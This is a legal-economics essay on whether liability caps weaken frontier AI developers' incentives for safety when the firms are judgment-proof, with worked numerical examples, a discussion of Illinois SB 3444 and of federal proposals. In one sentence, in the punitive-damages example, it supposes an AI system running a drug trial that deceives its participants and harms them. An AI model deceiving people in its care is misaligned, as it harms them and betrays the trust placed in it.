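# Judgment-Proof AI Developers and the Deterrent Effect of a Liability Cap

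## What is a liability cap, and why might it make no difference?

A liability cap is a statutory maximum on what a liable party must pay for one incident. Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry with a cap, because a single accident could cost more than most companies own. Lawyers and legislators now argue over whether similar protection should apply to frontier AI developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No company can pay more than it has, so a cap set above a developer's wealth does not reduce the most it can lose. Both sides of the argument tend to assume that a cap does reduce a developer's potential loss.

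### How liability deters

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever wrongfully or dangerously caused the harm. Besides compensating victims, it is supposed to discourage harm before it happens. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does will spend money on care (effort that lowers the probability or size of harm) as long as the care costs less than the payments it avoids. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that frontier AI creates risks for outsiders, a negative externality, and that liability makes the developer bear the cost.

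Courts apply two main standards of liability. An injurer is liable for negligence only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American developers already owe everyone a general duty of reasonable care, so negligence covers them by default. Strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and courts are slow to add to the list.

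Two other bodies of law limit how much victims can collect. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but owe none of its debts, so a victim cannot pursue their houses or other investments. Bankruptcy is the court process for a company that cannot pay what it owes. Its creditors, including victims, share whatever assets it has, and much of what they are still owed may never be paid. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it is liable for. This depends on the particular harm, so the same developer can be judgment-proof for a catastrophe but able to pay for a data breach.

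### A firm with $50 billion to lose

The puzzle involves four quantities. The harm, H, is the whole social loss from an incident, whether or not anyone can sue for it. Payable liability, L, is the part of the harm that courts would order the developer to pay if it had unlimited funds and no cap applied. Assets at risk, A, are the most that the developer's owners can lose to legal claims. The cap is K. After an incident, the developer pays the smallest of L, A and K.

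Suppose A is $50 billion, and Congress is choosing between no cap, a cap of $60 billion and a cap of $10 billion. The developer would pay the following amounts.

| Payable liability | No cap | $60 billion cap | $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| $200 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |

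The $60 billion cap changes no figure in the table, and would change none for any other value of L, because the firm runs out of money before it reaches the cap. The firm should therefore be indifferent to that cap and take the same care with or without it. The $10 billion cap, by contrast, saves the firm $20 billion in the second row and $40 billion in the third.

If the $200 billion disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and the firm looks only at its average payments, then the risk costs the firm $500 million a year with no cap or with the $60 billion cap. With the $10 billion cap, the risk costs it $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $300 million a year would therefore be worth buying for the firm in the first two cases but not the third. A safeguard at $1 billion a year would still be worth buying for society, which faces an average loss of at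 least $2 billion a year, but the firm would refuse it under all three rules because its limited wealth weakens the deterrent even without a cap.

Van der Merwe and his coauthors also conclude that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to guard against harms whose damages would exceed its capitalization. A cap therefore affects deterrence only if it is lower than the company's capitalization.

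### What a cap is not

A liability cap is easily confused with limited liability and channeling. Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts, while a cap limits what the company itself owes. Channeling places all liability on one party and bars claims against its suppliers, investors and partners. It often comes up alongside caps because it determines whether victims can recover from anyone else. If the law caps what a developer pays but lets victims sue its cloud provider, they may still collect more than the cap. If the law also channels liability to the developer, the cap is the most they can collect from anyone involved.

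The most important confusion in current AI policy is between a liability cap and a safe harbor, or immunity. A cap leaves the developer liable but limits how much it must pay in damages. A safe harbor removes the liability for a developer that meets certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbor in which developers that opt in to oversight by private certifying bodies would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. A pure cap would limit liability without requiring anything of the developer in return.

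The best-known American bill of this type was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444. It provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met the bill's conditions. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. Some press summaries listed such weapons as a separate kind of critical harm, which made the bill sound broader than it was.

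The conditions were fairly light. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow that protocol before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It did not need these documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Alternatively, the developer could agree to be bound by certain European Union requirements or sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation.

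The bill set no maximum on what a developer could owe. Its $1 billion figure was the amount of damage at which protection started. A negligent developer would have owed the full amount for $900 million of property damage, but nothing for $1 billion if it met the conditions. A firm's wealth can make a cap irrelevant, but it would not have made this bill irrelevant. The $50 billion firm above would have gone from paying $50 billion for the worst disaster to paying nothing. A startup with $2 billion to lose, for which a $10 billion cap is meaningless, would also have paid nothing.

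In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Drexel law professor Anat Lior says that intent and recklessness are unusual tests for highly dangerous activities, where the injurer's state of mind typically does not matter. Weil told Munis that the bill required very little in exchange for near-total protection. Munis adds that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan. That is slightly unfair, because the bill made following the plan a condition of protection, so a victim could have contested compliance in court, although the condition applied only until the model's release.

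Cutinello, reporting for the Illinois outlet The Daily Line, described SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI, and the company publicly backed it in April. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". By mid-May, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), OpenAI had disavowed the safe harbor and joined Anthropic in endorsing a stronger bill, SB 315. The legislature never adopted SB 3444. The official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), records no vote, and on May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, still showed that as the last action in mid-July. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on July 6, and Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls its third-party audit requirement the first of its kind.

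### The case for a cap and the case against

Supporters of liability caps first argue that a cap can make compulsory insurance practical. Insurers will not sell unlimited coverage, but they may sell a policy that covers liability up to a statutory cap, and a legislature can then require that policy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 took this approach for nuclear power, and van der Merwe and his coauthors suggested it as a possible model for AI.

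The second concern is innovation. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an industry anxious to avoid open-ended liability that could slow development or deployment. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company supported approaches like the Illinois bill because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI was defending a safe harbor, but the same reasoning extends to a cap.

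Supporters' third argument is predictability, and it is a decent one. Each state has its own tort law, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over whether a developer is liable for a stranger's misuse of its model. A suit can take years or even decades to reach judgment. Judges sometimes reduce very large awards because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, but nobody can know in advance whether they will. A cap would at least give a company's directors and lenders one firm number.

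The one objection to a cap is that a developer that pays for less of the harm will do less to prevent it. Weil argues that Price-Anderson makes sense only if you see liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. He says regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so developers or their insurers should bear the risk of catastrophe. On innovation, he argues that full liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, the government can subsidize them directly.

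Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail once a disaster would bankrupt the developer. He proposes charging the developer for the catastrophic risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 participants and does each of them $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million. Existing doctrine is a serious obstacle to such awards because it normally requires malice or recklessness. A low cap could also limit them. If K were $1 billion and covered punitive damages, it would block half of the charge in this example, even though the developer could easily afford to pay it all.

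Arguments for and against a liability cap both assume that it reduces what a firm would pay. A $60 billion cap does not reduce what a $50 billion firm would pay, so it can neither free money for that firm's research nor make the firm careless. An advocate who claims that a cap would bring large benefits but is too high to weaken deterrence should explain how both can be true of the same company.

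### US policy in December 2026

No American statute appears to cap what a frontier AI developer must pay for harm. In April, Tech Newsday reported that no federal law defined responsibility for an AI-driven disaster. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that Crowell treats as a de facto national framework, but these concern safety and transparency. Developers therefore face ordinary tort law, under which their liability is uncertain.

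The Trump administration has spoken against liability exemptions for AI labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the government should not give the labs an exemption, "which is what they are asking for", and that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the position on CNBC the following week, saying that the labs wanted a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

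The labs' exact requests are less clear. FedScoop points to two possibilities. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry works toward voluntary standards. That waiver appears unrelated to damages for victims. The other possible request is OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, whose safe harbor the company had disavowed months before. Bessent was also speaking of exemptions, and his remarks don't indicate what he would think of a high cap.

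Recent proposals would mostly increase liability, and they come from both parties. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft that would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which Wu first reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). According to the National Law Review, it would create a federal right to sue developers when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person committed it, and would leave state law in place. SB 3444 used a similar test, whether the conduct would be criminal if a human committed it, to help decide when a developer escaped liability.

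The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would reverse the Illinois approach even more directly by imposing strict liability on frontier developers for roughly the disasters that SB 3444 would have excused: at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would exempt deployers, infrastructure providers and end users, and void contracts that would make others reimburse the developer. This resembles channeling but doesn't go as far, because existing negligence and product liability claims would remain in place.

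The institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is plausible for harms that a developer can pay for. For larger harms, A still limits the incentive, because strict liability raises L without changing A. The institute itself warns of failures too large for any "victim, deployer, or insurer" to absorb, and they might well be too large for a developer to absorb too.

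The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will be friendlier to such bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that a business group has called for AI liability rules. But most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the National Law Review reports that Democrats disagree among themselves about liability. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

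## Why does a firm that cannot pay take too little care?

Even without a cap, the $50 billion firm above would refuse a $1 billion safeguard whose benefit to society exceeds its cost, because the firm cannot lose more than A, its assets at risk. Economists call this the judgment proof problem. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983), one of the first formal analyses, compared negligence with strict liability for injurers who cannot buy insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) added insurance and the decision whether to take up a risky activity. Shavell credits Summers with the comparison of the two rules, but most later work starts from Shavell's model.

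### The basic model

Suppose a single injurer can spend x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The accident always does the same harm, H, and the victims can do nothing to prevent it. Suppose also that a court would hold the injurer liable for all the harm, so L equals H.

Society bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H. Efficient care, x*, is the spending that minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so 1 + p′(x*)H = 0, where p′ is the rate at which p changes as spending rises.

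A strictly liable firm whose assets, A, are less than the harm, H, faces an expected cost of x + p(x)A instead of x + p(x)H, because it can't pay more than it has. It spends on safety until the last dollar reduces its expected damages by one dollar. Since those damages cover only part of the harm, another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm. If A is a tenth of H, the firm stops spending when the last dollar prevents ten dollars of expected harm.

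Shavell proves that under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A risk-neutral injurer takes efficient care only when it could pay for the whole harm. Shavell also proves that under negligence, there is a threshold of assets, always lower than the harm, above which an injurer takes all the care the law requires. Below it, the injurer takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

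### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $100 billion accident. The developer has $50 billion to lose and can choose one of three safety budgets.

| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's expected damages | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
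| $0.2 billion | 1% | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $0.5 billion | 0.6% | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

Under strict liability the firm spends $200 million on care, although $500 million would be best for society. Spending the extra $300 million would prevent $400 million of expected harm but save the firm only $200 million in expected damages.

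The mistake costs society just $100 million here, because the first $200 million buys most of the available safety. But a poorer firm, with less than $20 billion to lose, would spend nothing on safety, and the total cost to society would be $2 billion.

Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the courts set due care at $0.5 billion. A firm that spends this much owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so complying costs it $0.5 billion. Its best alternative is still to spend $0.2 billion and expect $0.5 billion in damages, for a total of $0.7 billion. The firm therefore takes efficient care, even though it could pay for only half of the harm.

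The same arithmetic gives the choice of a firm of any size.

| Assets at risk | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $20 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $20 billion to $30 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $30 billion to $75 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| More than $75 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

(In Shavell's model a strictly liable firm would need the full $100 billion. The threshold is $75 billion here because the firm has only three budgets to choose from.)

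Negligence is the more robust rule because a firm that complies owes nothing. Under strict liability, spending an extra $0.3 billion on care makes an accident less likely, but the firm still loses everything if one happens. Under negligence, the same spending eliminates all $500 million of expected damages. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, describe this as one subsidy offsetting another. Limited assets subsidize a careless firm because victims absorb the harm it can't pay for, while negligence subsidizes a careful firm because victims absorb the harm that remains after it has taken the care the law requires.

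### What negligence asks of the courts

Under strict liability, a court needs to know who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it also needs to know how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken. In the example, the court would have to know that spending $0.5 billion would have reduced the risk to 0.6%, even if the firm never spent that much. Courts have long experience with car accidents but would have very little with frontier AI, and Weil's objection that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe applies to judges too.

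If the court sets due care too low, the firm does only the minimum. Setting it too high can be worse when the firm is short of assets. The $50 billion firm will comply with any standard that costs it less than $0.7 billion. If it expects a jury to demand $0.8 billion, it goes back to spending $0.2 billion. A firm with $100 billion to lose would meet that standard, because its best alternative costs $1.1 billion.

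Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, conclude that courts should require less care from poorer injurers. A firm with $25 billion to lose can spend $0.2 billion on care and expect $0.25 billion in damages, for a total cost of $0.45 billion. It will ignore a $0.5 billion standard because complying would cost more, but a standard just under $0.45 billion would more than double its spending on care. In their model, the best standard is either efficient care or the most care the injurer can be induced to take, whichever is less. The reasoning is sound, but I doubt that many judges would tell the victims of a disaster that the company had a lower safety standard to meet because it was poor.

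Causation raises a more serious problem, because a negligent firm can usually escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken due care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that the standard model leaves this defense out. In the example, a firm that spends $0.2 billion on care has a 1% chance of an accident, and due care would have left a 0.6% chance. Its negligence therefore accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of the risk. If courts could tell exactly which accidents due care would have prevented, the firm's expected damages would be $0.2 billion and its total cost $0.4 billion. Complying costs $0.5 billion, so the firm no longer complies.

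With a perfect causation defense, the firm takes due care only if it has at least $75 billion to lose, the same threshold as under strict liability, so negligence loses its entire advantage. Real courts cannot perfectly separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones, and a firm may have trouble proving that its disaster was unavoidable. Negligence keeps its advantage only if courts hold the careless firm liable in those doubtful cases.

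### When care uses up the firm's money

Shavell treats care as effort, like a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But a company mostly pays for care with money that claimants could otherwise have taken. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) shows that, as a result, a firm at risk of bankruptcy can take too much care under strict liability rather than too little.

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simpler version. A firm with assets A that spends x on care has A − x left to lose, so it minimizes x + p(x)(A − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. If an accident bankrupts the firm, each dollar it spent on care is a dollar that claimants do not get. A dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars in expectation, and the victims in effect pay the rest.

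The subsidy equals the probability of the accident, so it is tiny when accidents are very unlikely. In the example, it would save the $50 billion firm $2 million in expected damages on the smaller safety budget and $3 million on the larger one. This reduces the smaller budget's cost advantage for the firm from $100 million to $99 million, so the firm still chooses it.

The equations also show that a firm would rarely overspend, because its remaining assets, A − x*, would have to exceed 1 − p(x*) times the harm. The firm would need to be able to pay more than 99.4% of the damage if the chance of an accident were 0.6%, and more than 70% if the chance were 30%. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise notes that the effect matters less as harm becomes less probable. Beard's result is correct, but it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.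 It also doesn't apply to a statutory cap, because, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe, the cap stays the same however much the firm spends on care.

Monetary care also complicates the choice between negligence and strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that a risk-averse injurer takes more care under negligence when care is non-monetary, but that injurers, including corporations, take more care under strict liability when care is monetary. Miceli and Segerson also study monetary care, but find that negligence produces efficient care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does.

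The causation defense explains most of the disagreement between Miceli and Segerson and MacMinn. Miceli and Segerson assume that a negligent injurer pays for every accident, while in MacMinn's model a negligent injurer is less likely to pay than a strictly liable one. The lower chance of paying reduces the subsidy for care, so strict liability leads to more care. For the $50 billion firm, however, the difference in subsidy is worth less than $2 million, and the firm would spend $0.2 billion on care under either rule. Whether courts accept the causation defense matters far more to this firm than whether its care costs money.

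### Making accidents smaller

The argument so far assumes that care makes accidents less likely but doesn't change their size. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest compare this with care that reduces the size of the harm, or both its size and its likelihood. For example, navigation equipment makes a shipwreck less likely, while lifeboats save passengers if one happens. For an AI developer, the equivalent of lifeboats might include a way to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

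Suppose a $100 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening whatever the firm does, but a $200 million containment system would reduce the harm to $40 billion. The system would prevent $600 million of expected harm, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost. A firm that can pay at most $50 billion expects to pay $500 million in damages without the system. With it, the firm expects to pay $400 million in damages plus $200 million for the system, or $600 million in total. The firm therefore does not install the system, even though it could pay the $40 billion in full.

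When care affects only the size of the harm, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that the firm takes either efficient care or none. It takes efficient care only if its assets at least equal the reduced harm plus the ratio of the cost of care to the probability of an accident. Here the threshold is $40 billion plus $20 billion, or $60 billion. A poorer firm spends nothing, because once it is bankrupt, the size of the unpaid claims does not matter to its owners. A cheaper system that reduced the harm to $60 billion would save the $50 billion firm nothing.

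If one measure reduces both the probability and the size of the harm, a firm takes either efficient care or too little. If it can buy prevention and containment separately, it may skip containment and overspend on prevention. The $50 billion firm would lose $50 billion in an accident without containment and $40 billion with it. Without containment, it therefore has more reason to prevent accidents than a firm that had bought the right amount of each.

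A negligence rule helps here too. If courts treat the containment system as due care, a firm will install it with only $20 billion to lose. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, this advantage holds even with the causation defense, because a firm without the system still owes the extra $60 billion of harm, up to its assets. They leave open whether courts would divide the harm that way.

Weil proposes using punitive damages after smaller accidents. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that extra damages in cases where the firm can pay can make up for cases where it cannot, but only if care affects the probability of an accident and not the size of the harm, and the firm could pay for the average harm. If care affects the size of the harm, punitive damages can backfire. Suppose a court would raise the award for the contained, $40 billion accident to $50 billion. The firm would then lose everything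 with or without containment, so it would have no reason to pay for containment.

### Whether to release the model at all

Limited assets also affect which activities a firm takes up. In Shavell's example, an electric utility has only $100 million to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

The strictly liable developer in the main example expects to pay $0.7 billion for safety and damages, so it releases any model it values at more than that. But at the level of care it chooses, the release costs society $1.2 billion. If the developer values the model at $0.9 billion and the model benefits no one else, its release makes society $0.3 billion worse off.

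Negligence is worse at preventing the release of models that cost society more than they are worth. A firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so even a firm with unlimited funds would release any model worth more than $0.5 billion, although the cost to society is $1.1 billion. For each model that the $50 billion firm would release under either rule, negligence saves society $100 million by improving care. For each model worth between $0.5 billion and $0.7 billion, which the firm would release only under negligence, society loses between $400 million and $600 million. The better rule therefore depends partly on how many of these marginal models there are. The firm would release a flagship model that earns billions under both rules, so for that model the better care under negligence matters more.

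### Why the firm does not insure

A firm that cannot pay has little reason to buy liability insurance, although insurance could in principle fix both problems because the premiums would cover the full expected harm. Shavell imagines an injurer with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If the injurer buys full coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne.

In the main example, full coverage at a fair price and with efficient care would cost the firm $0.6 billion in premiums and $0.5 billion in safety spending. Going uninsured costs it $0.7 billion in all, so insurance would make it $0.4 billion worse off. A firm that looks only at average costs never buys coverage in this position. A risk-averse firm buys none if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level, it buys full coverage and takes efficient care if the insurer can observe its care and set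 the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the critical level is higher, and a firm above it buys only partial coverage. Under negligence, nobody in the model needs insurance because it is cheaper to take due care and avoid liability, though uncertainty about what a court will decide could change that.

A legislature could make insurance compulsory, which is one of the main reasons people give for a cap. In Shavell's model, the result depends entirely on what insurers can observe. A firm with full coverage takes efficient care if its premiums fall as care rises, but otherwise takes none, because the insurer pays for everything. He describes a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. The utility might have paid for extra inspections and training to protect its own $200 million, but with the policy it might not bother. AI insurers would have the same problem if they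 could not tell a careful developer from a careless one.

Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because a stricter one keeps out firms whose activities are worth more than the harm they are expected to cause. A $100 billion requirement would bar the developer with $50 billion in assets from releasing a model worth $5 billion, even though the expected cost to society, including safety spending, is $1.2 billion.

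## What does a cap change for a firm whose assets already limit what it pays?

A cap adds a second limit on a developer's losses, beyond the one set by its own wealth. We assume for now that courts would charge the developer for the whole harm, so its payable liability equals H. After an accident, the firm then pays the smallest of H, its assets A and the cap K. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest treat limited assets and liability caps alike, as an upper limit on the damages an injurer pays.

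If K is at or above A, the cap changes nothing. If K is below A, the cap reduces the firm's expected payment by

∫ P(H > h) dh, from h = K to h = A,

where P(H > h) is the probability of an accident that does more than h of harm.

The integral can be read one dollar of damages at a time. The firm loses its first dollar in any accident, but its forty-billionth only if the harm reaches $40 billion. Its expected payment is the sum of the chances of losing each dollar it has. A cap protects the dollars from K up to A, so it lowers the expected payment by the sum of the chances of losing those dollars.

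Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets faces three possible accidents each year: a 4% chance of a $5 billion accident, a 1% chance of a $30 billion accident and a 0.5% chance of a $200 billion accident. The firm can pay only $50 billion for the largest accident, so its expected payment without a cap is $750 million a year. If Congress caps liability at $10 billion, the firm no longer pays the $20 billion between $10 billion and $30 billion in either of the two larger accidents. Those accidents have a combined probability of 1.5%, so this saves an expected $300 million a year. The firm also no longer pays the $20 billion between $30 billion and $50 billion in the largest accident, which saves another $100 million. The cap therefore reduces its expected payment by $400 million a year.

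If a cap K is already below the firm's assets A, lowering it by one dollar saves the firm P(H > K) dollars in expectation. In the example, a cut from $50 billion to $49 billion saves the firm $5 million a year, while a cut from $11 billion to $10 billion saves it $15 million. The saving from each further dollar never shrinks as the cap falls, because any accident that does more than $49 billion of harm also does more than $10 billion.

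Removing a cap raises the most a firm can pay only from the cap, K, to the value of its assets, A. If A is far below the harm, H, most of the judgment-proof problem remains. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest call removing a cap "an obvious solution" but don't analyze it further.

### Small, middling and ruinous harms

A cap matters for every harm above it, including harms larger than the firm's assets. People often say that it doesn't matter for these larger harms because they would bankrupt the firm anyway. But in a $200 billion accident, a $10 billion cap saves the $50 billion firm $40 billion and keeps it in business. That accident accounts for half of the $400 million a year that the cap saves the firm.

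| Size of harm | Payment without cap | Payment with cap K, below A | Fall in payment | Incentive to make the accident slightly smaller | Incentive to make the accident rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to K | H | H | None | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Between K and A | H | K | H − K | Lost | Weaker |
| Above A | A | K | A − K | Already gone without the cap | Weaker |

The last two columns differ because preventing an accident saves the firm its whole payment, while shrinking one saves it only the change in the payment. If the $50 billion firm could shrink a $150 billion accident to $140 billion, it would save nothing with or without a cap. If it could shrink a $30 billion accident to $25 billion, it would save $5 billion without a cap and nothing with a $10 billion cap.

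A cap reduces the value to the firm of preventing the $150 billion accident altogether from $50 billion to $10 billion, a fall of 80%. For the $30 billion accident, the fall is two-thirds. So a cap most weakens the firm's incentive to prevent disasters that would have bankrupted it, which are the ones the common statement leaves out.

### The $100 billion accident under three caps

The developer from the earlier example has $50 billion to lose and could cause a $100 billion accident. The chance of an accident is 2% if it spends nothing on safety, 1% if it spends $0.2 billion and 0.6% if it spends $0.5 billion. The table compares caps of $60 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion. Its three middle columns give the firm's total cost under strict liability, which is safety spending plus expected damages.

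| Cap | Cost if it spends $0 | Cost if it spends $0.2 billion | Cost if it spends $0.5 billion | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or $60 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $40 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.74 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.56 billion | $0 | $0 |

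The $40 billion cap binds, but it does not change any choice in the table. Under strict liability, it shifts $100 million of expected cost from the firm to the victims. Under negligence, it shifts no cost, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing.

The $10 billion cap ends the firm's safety spending under both rules and at least doubles the chance of an accident. Under strict liability, it saves the firm $0.5 billion and costs victims $1.3 billion in uncompensated harm, so society loses $0.8 billion. It also lowers the minimum value at which the firm will release a model, from $0.7 billion to $0.2 billion, although each release now costs society $2 billion.

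Under negligence, lowering the cap reduces care in two steps. Due care costs $0.5 billion. A firm that spends only $0.2 billion on care has a 1% chance of paying the cap, K, so its expected total cost is $0.2 billion plus 1% of K. That equals the cost of due care when K is $30 billion. The firm therefore takes due care if the cap is above $30 billion, spends $0.2 billion if it is between $20 billion and $30 billion, and spends nothing if it is below $20 billion.

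Under negligence, a cap between $30 billion and $50 billion can do harm because it leaves less room for judicial error. A $40 billion cap lowers the most expensive standard of care that the firm will meet from $0.7 billion to $0.6 billion. The causation defense is another concern because, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show, it can even make negligence worse than strict liability. If courts applied the defense perfectly, the firm would spend $0.2 billion on care at a $40 billion cap, just as it does under strict liability.

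The $40 billion cap appears harmless under strict liability partly because the firm has only three budgets to choose from. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prove that when a firm can buy any amount of prevention, its care falls as the threshold falls. Suppose every $200 million of spending halves the chance of the accident, starting from 2%. The strictly liable firm then spends about $359 million without a cap and $294 million with the $40 billion cap, and the chance of the accident rises from 0.58% to 0.72%. The firm saves $64 million on safety, and expected harm rises by $144 million.

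### A cap can end containment before it affects prevention

The table of harm bands covers only small reductions in the size of an accident. A large reduction can take the harm from above A to below it, and a cap can also remove the firm's incentive to make that reduction.

Suppose a $100 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening whatever the firm does, and a $50 million containment system would reduce the harm to $40 billion. Without a cap, a firm with $50 billion in assets expects to lose $500 million if it doesn't install the system and $450 million if it does, including the purchase price, so it installs the system. With a $40 billion cap, the firm would pay $40 billion in damages for an accident either way, so it doesn't install the system. This saves the firm $50 million but leaves expected harm $600 million higher.

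So the cap that left prevention unchanged under strict liability in the three-budget example ends containment. Reducing the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion never saved the firm anything. Its whole incentive came from the last $10 billion, the difference between its assets and the contained harm, and the cap removes that difference. By Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's condition, the firm needs at least $45 billion at stake to choose containment ($40 billion plus the system's cost divided by 1%), so any cap below that ends containment.

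A cap can lead a firm to spend more on preventing accidents while spending less on containing them. Suppose a firm with $70 billion to lose would install a $200 million containment system if there were no cap, but not under a $50 billion cap. An accident would then cost the capped firm $50 billion, rather than the $40 billion it would cost with the system and no cap, so the firm has more reason to prevent one. Someone who looked only at its prevention budget would think the cap had made the firm more careful.

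Under negligence, if installing the $50 million system counts as due care, the firm installs it under any cap above $5 billion, including the $10 billion cap that ended prevention.

### Trout's case for a high cap with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that a cap need not weaken deterrence if it is high enough and insurance is compulsory. Under its proposal, frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable for them.

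He accepts that a cap appears to create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, but answers that insolvency already limits what a developer pays. He argues that a legislature can improve on this by setting the cap "well above the expected solvency of liable parties" and requiring developers to carry insurance. Without any cap, premiums would be prohibitive.

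The formula supports his claim about the cap. If the cap K is above the firm's assets A, it doesn't change the existing deterrent, so any improvement has to come from the insurance.

Suppose the $50 billion developer is strictly liable up to $80 billion and must insure the full amount. If the insurer can see what the firm spends on safety and charges a fair premium, the firm's total cost is $1.6 billion with no safety spending, $1.0 billion with the $0.2 billion budget and $0.98 billion with the $0.5 billion budget. The firm therefore chooses the $0.5 billion budget, which is efficient. Without insurance it would have chosen $0.2 billion, even under unlimited liability. In this case Trout is right, and his package works better than a law with no cap. But the cap has to be high, because at $60 billion the firm would still choose the $0.2 billion budget.

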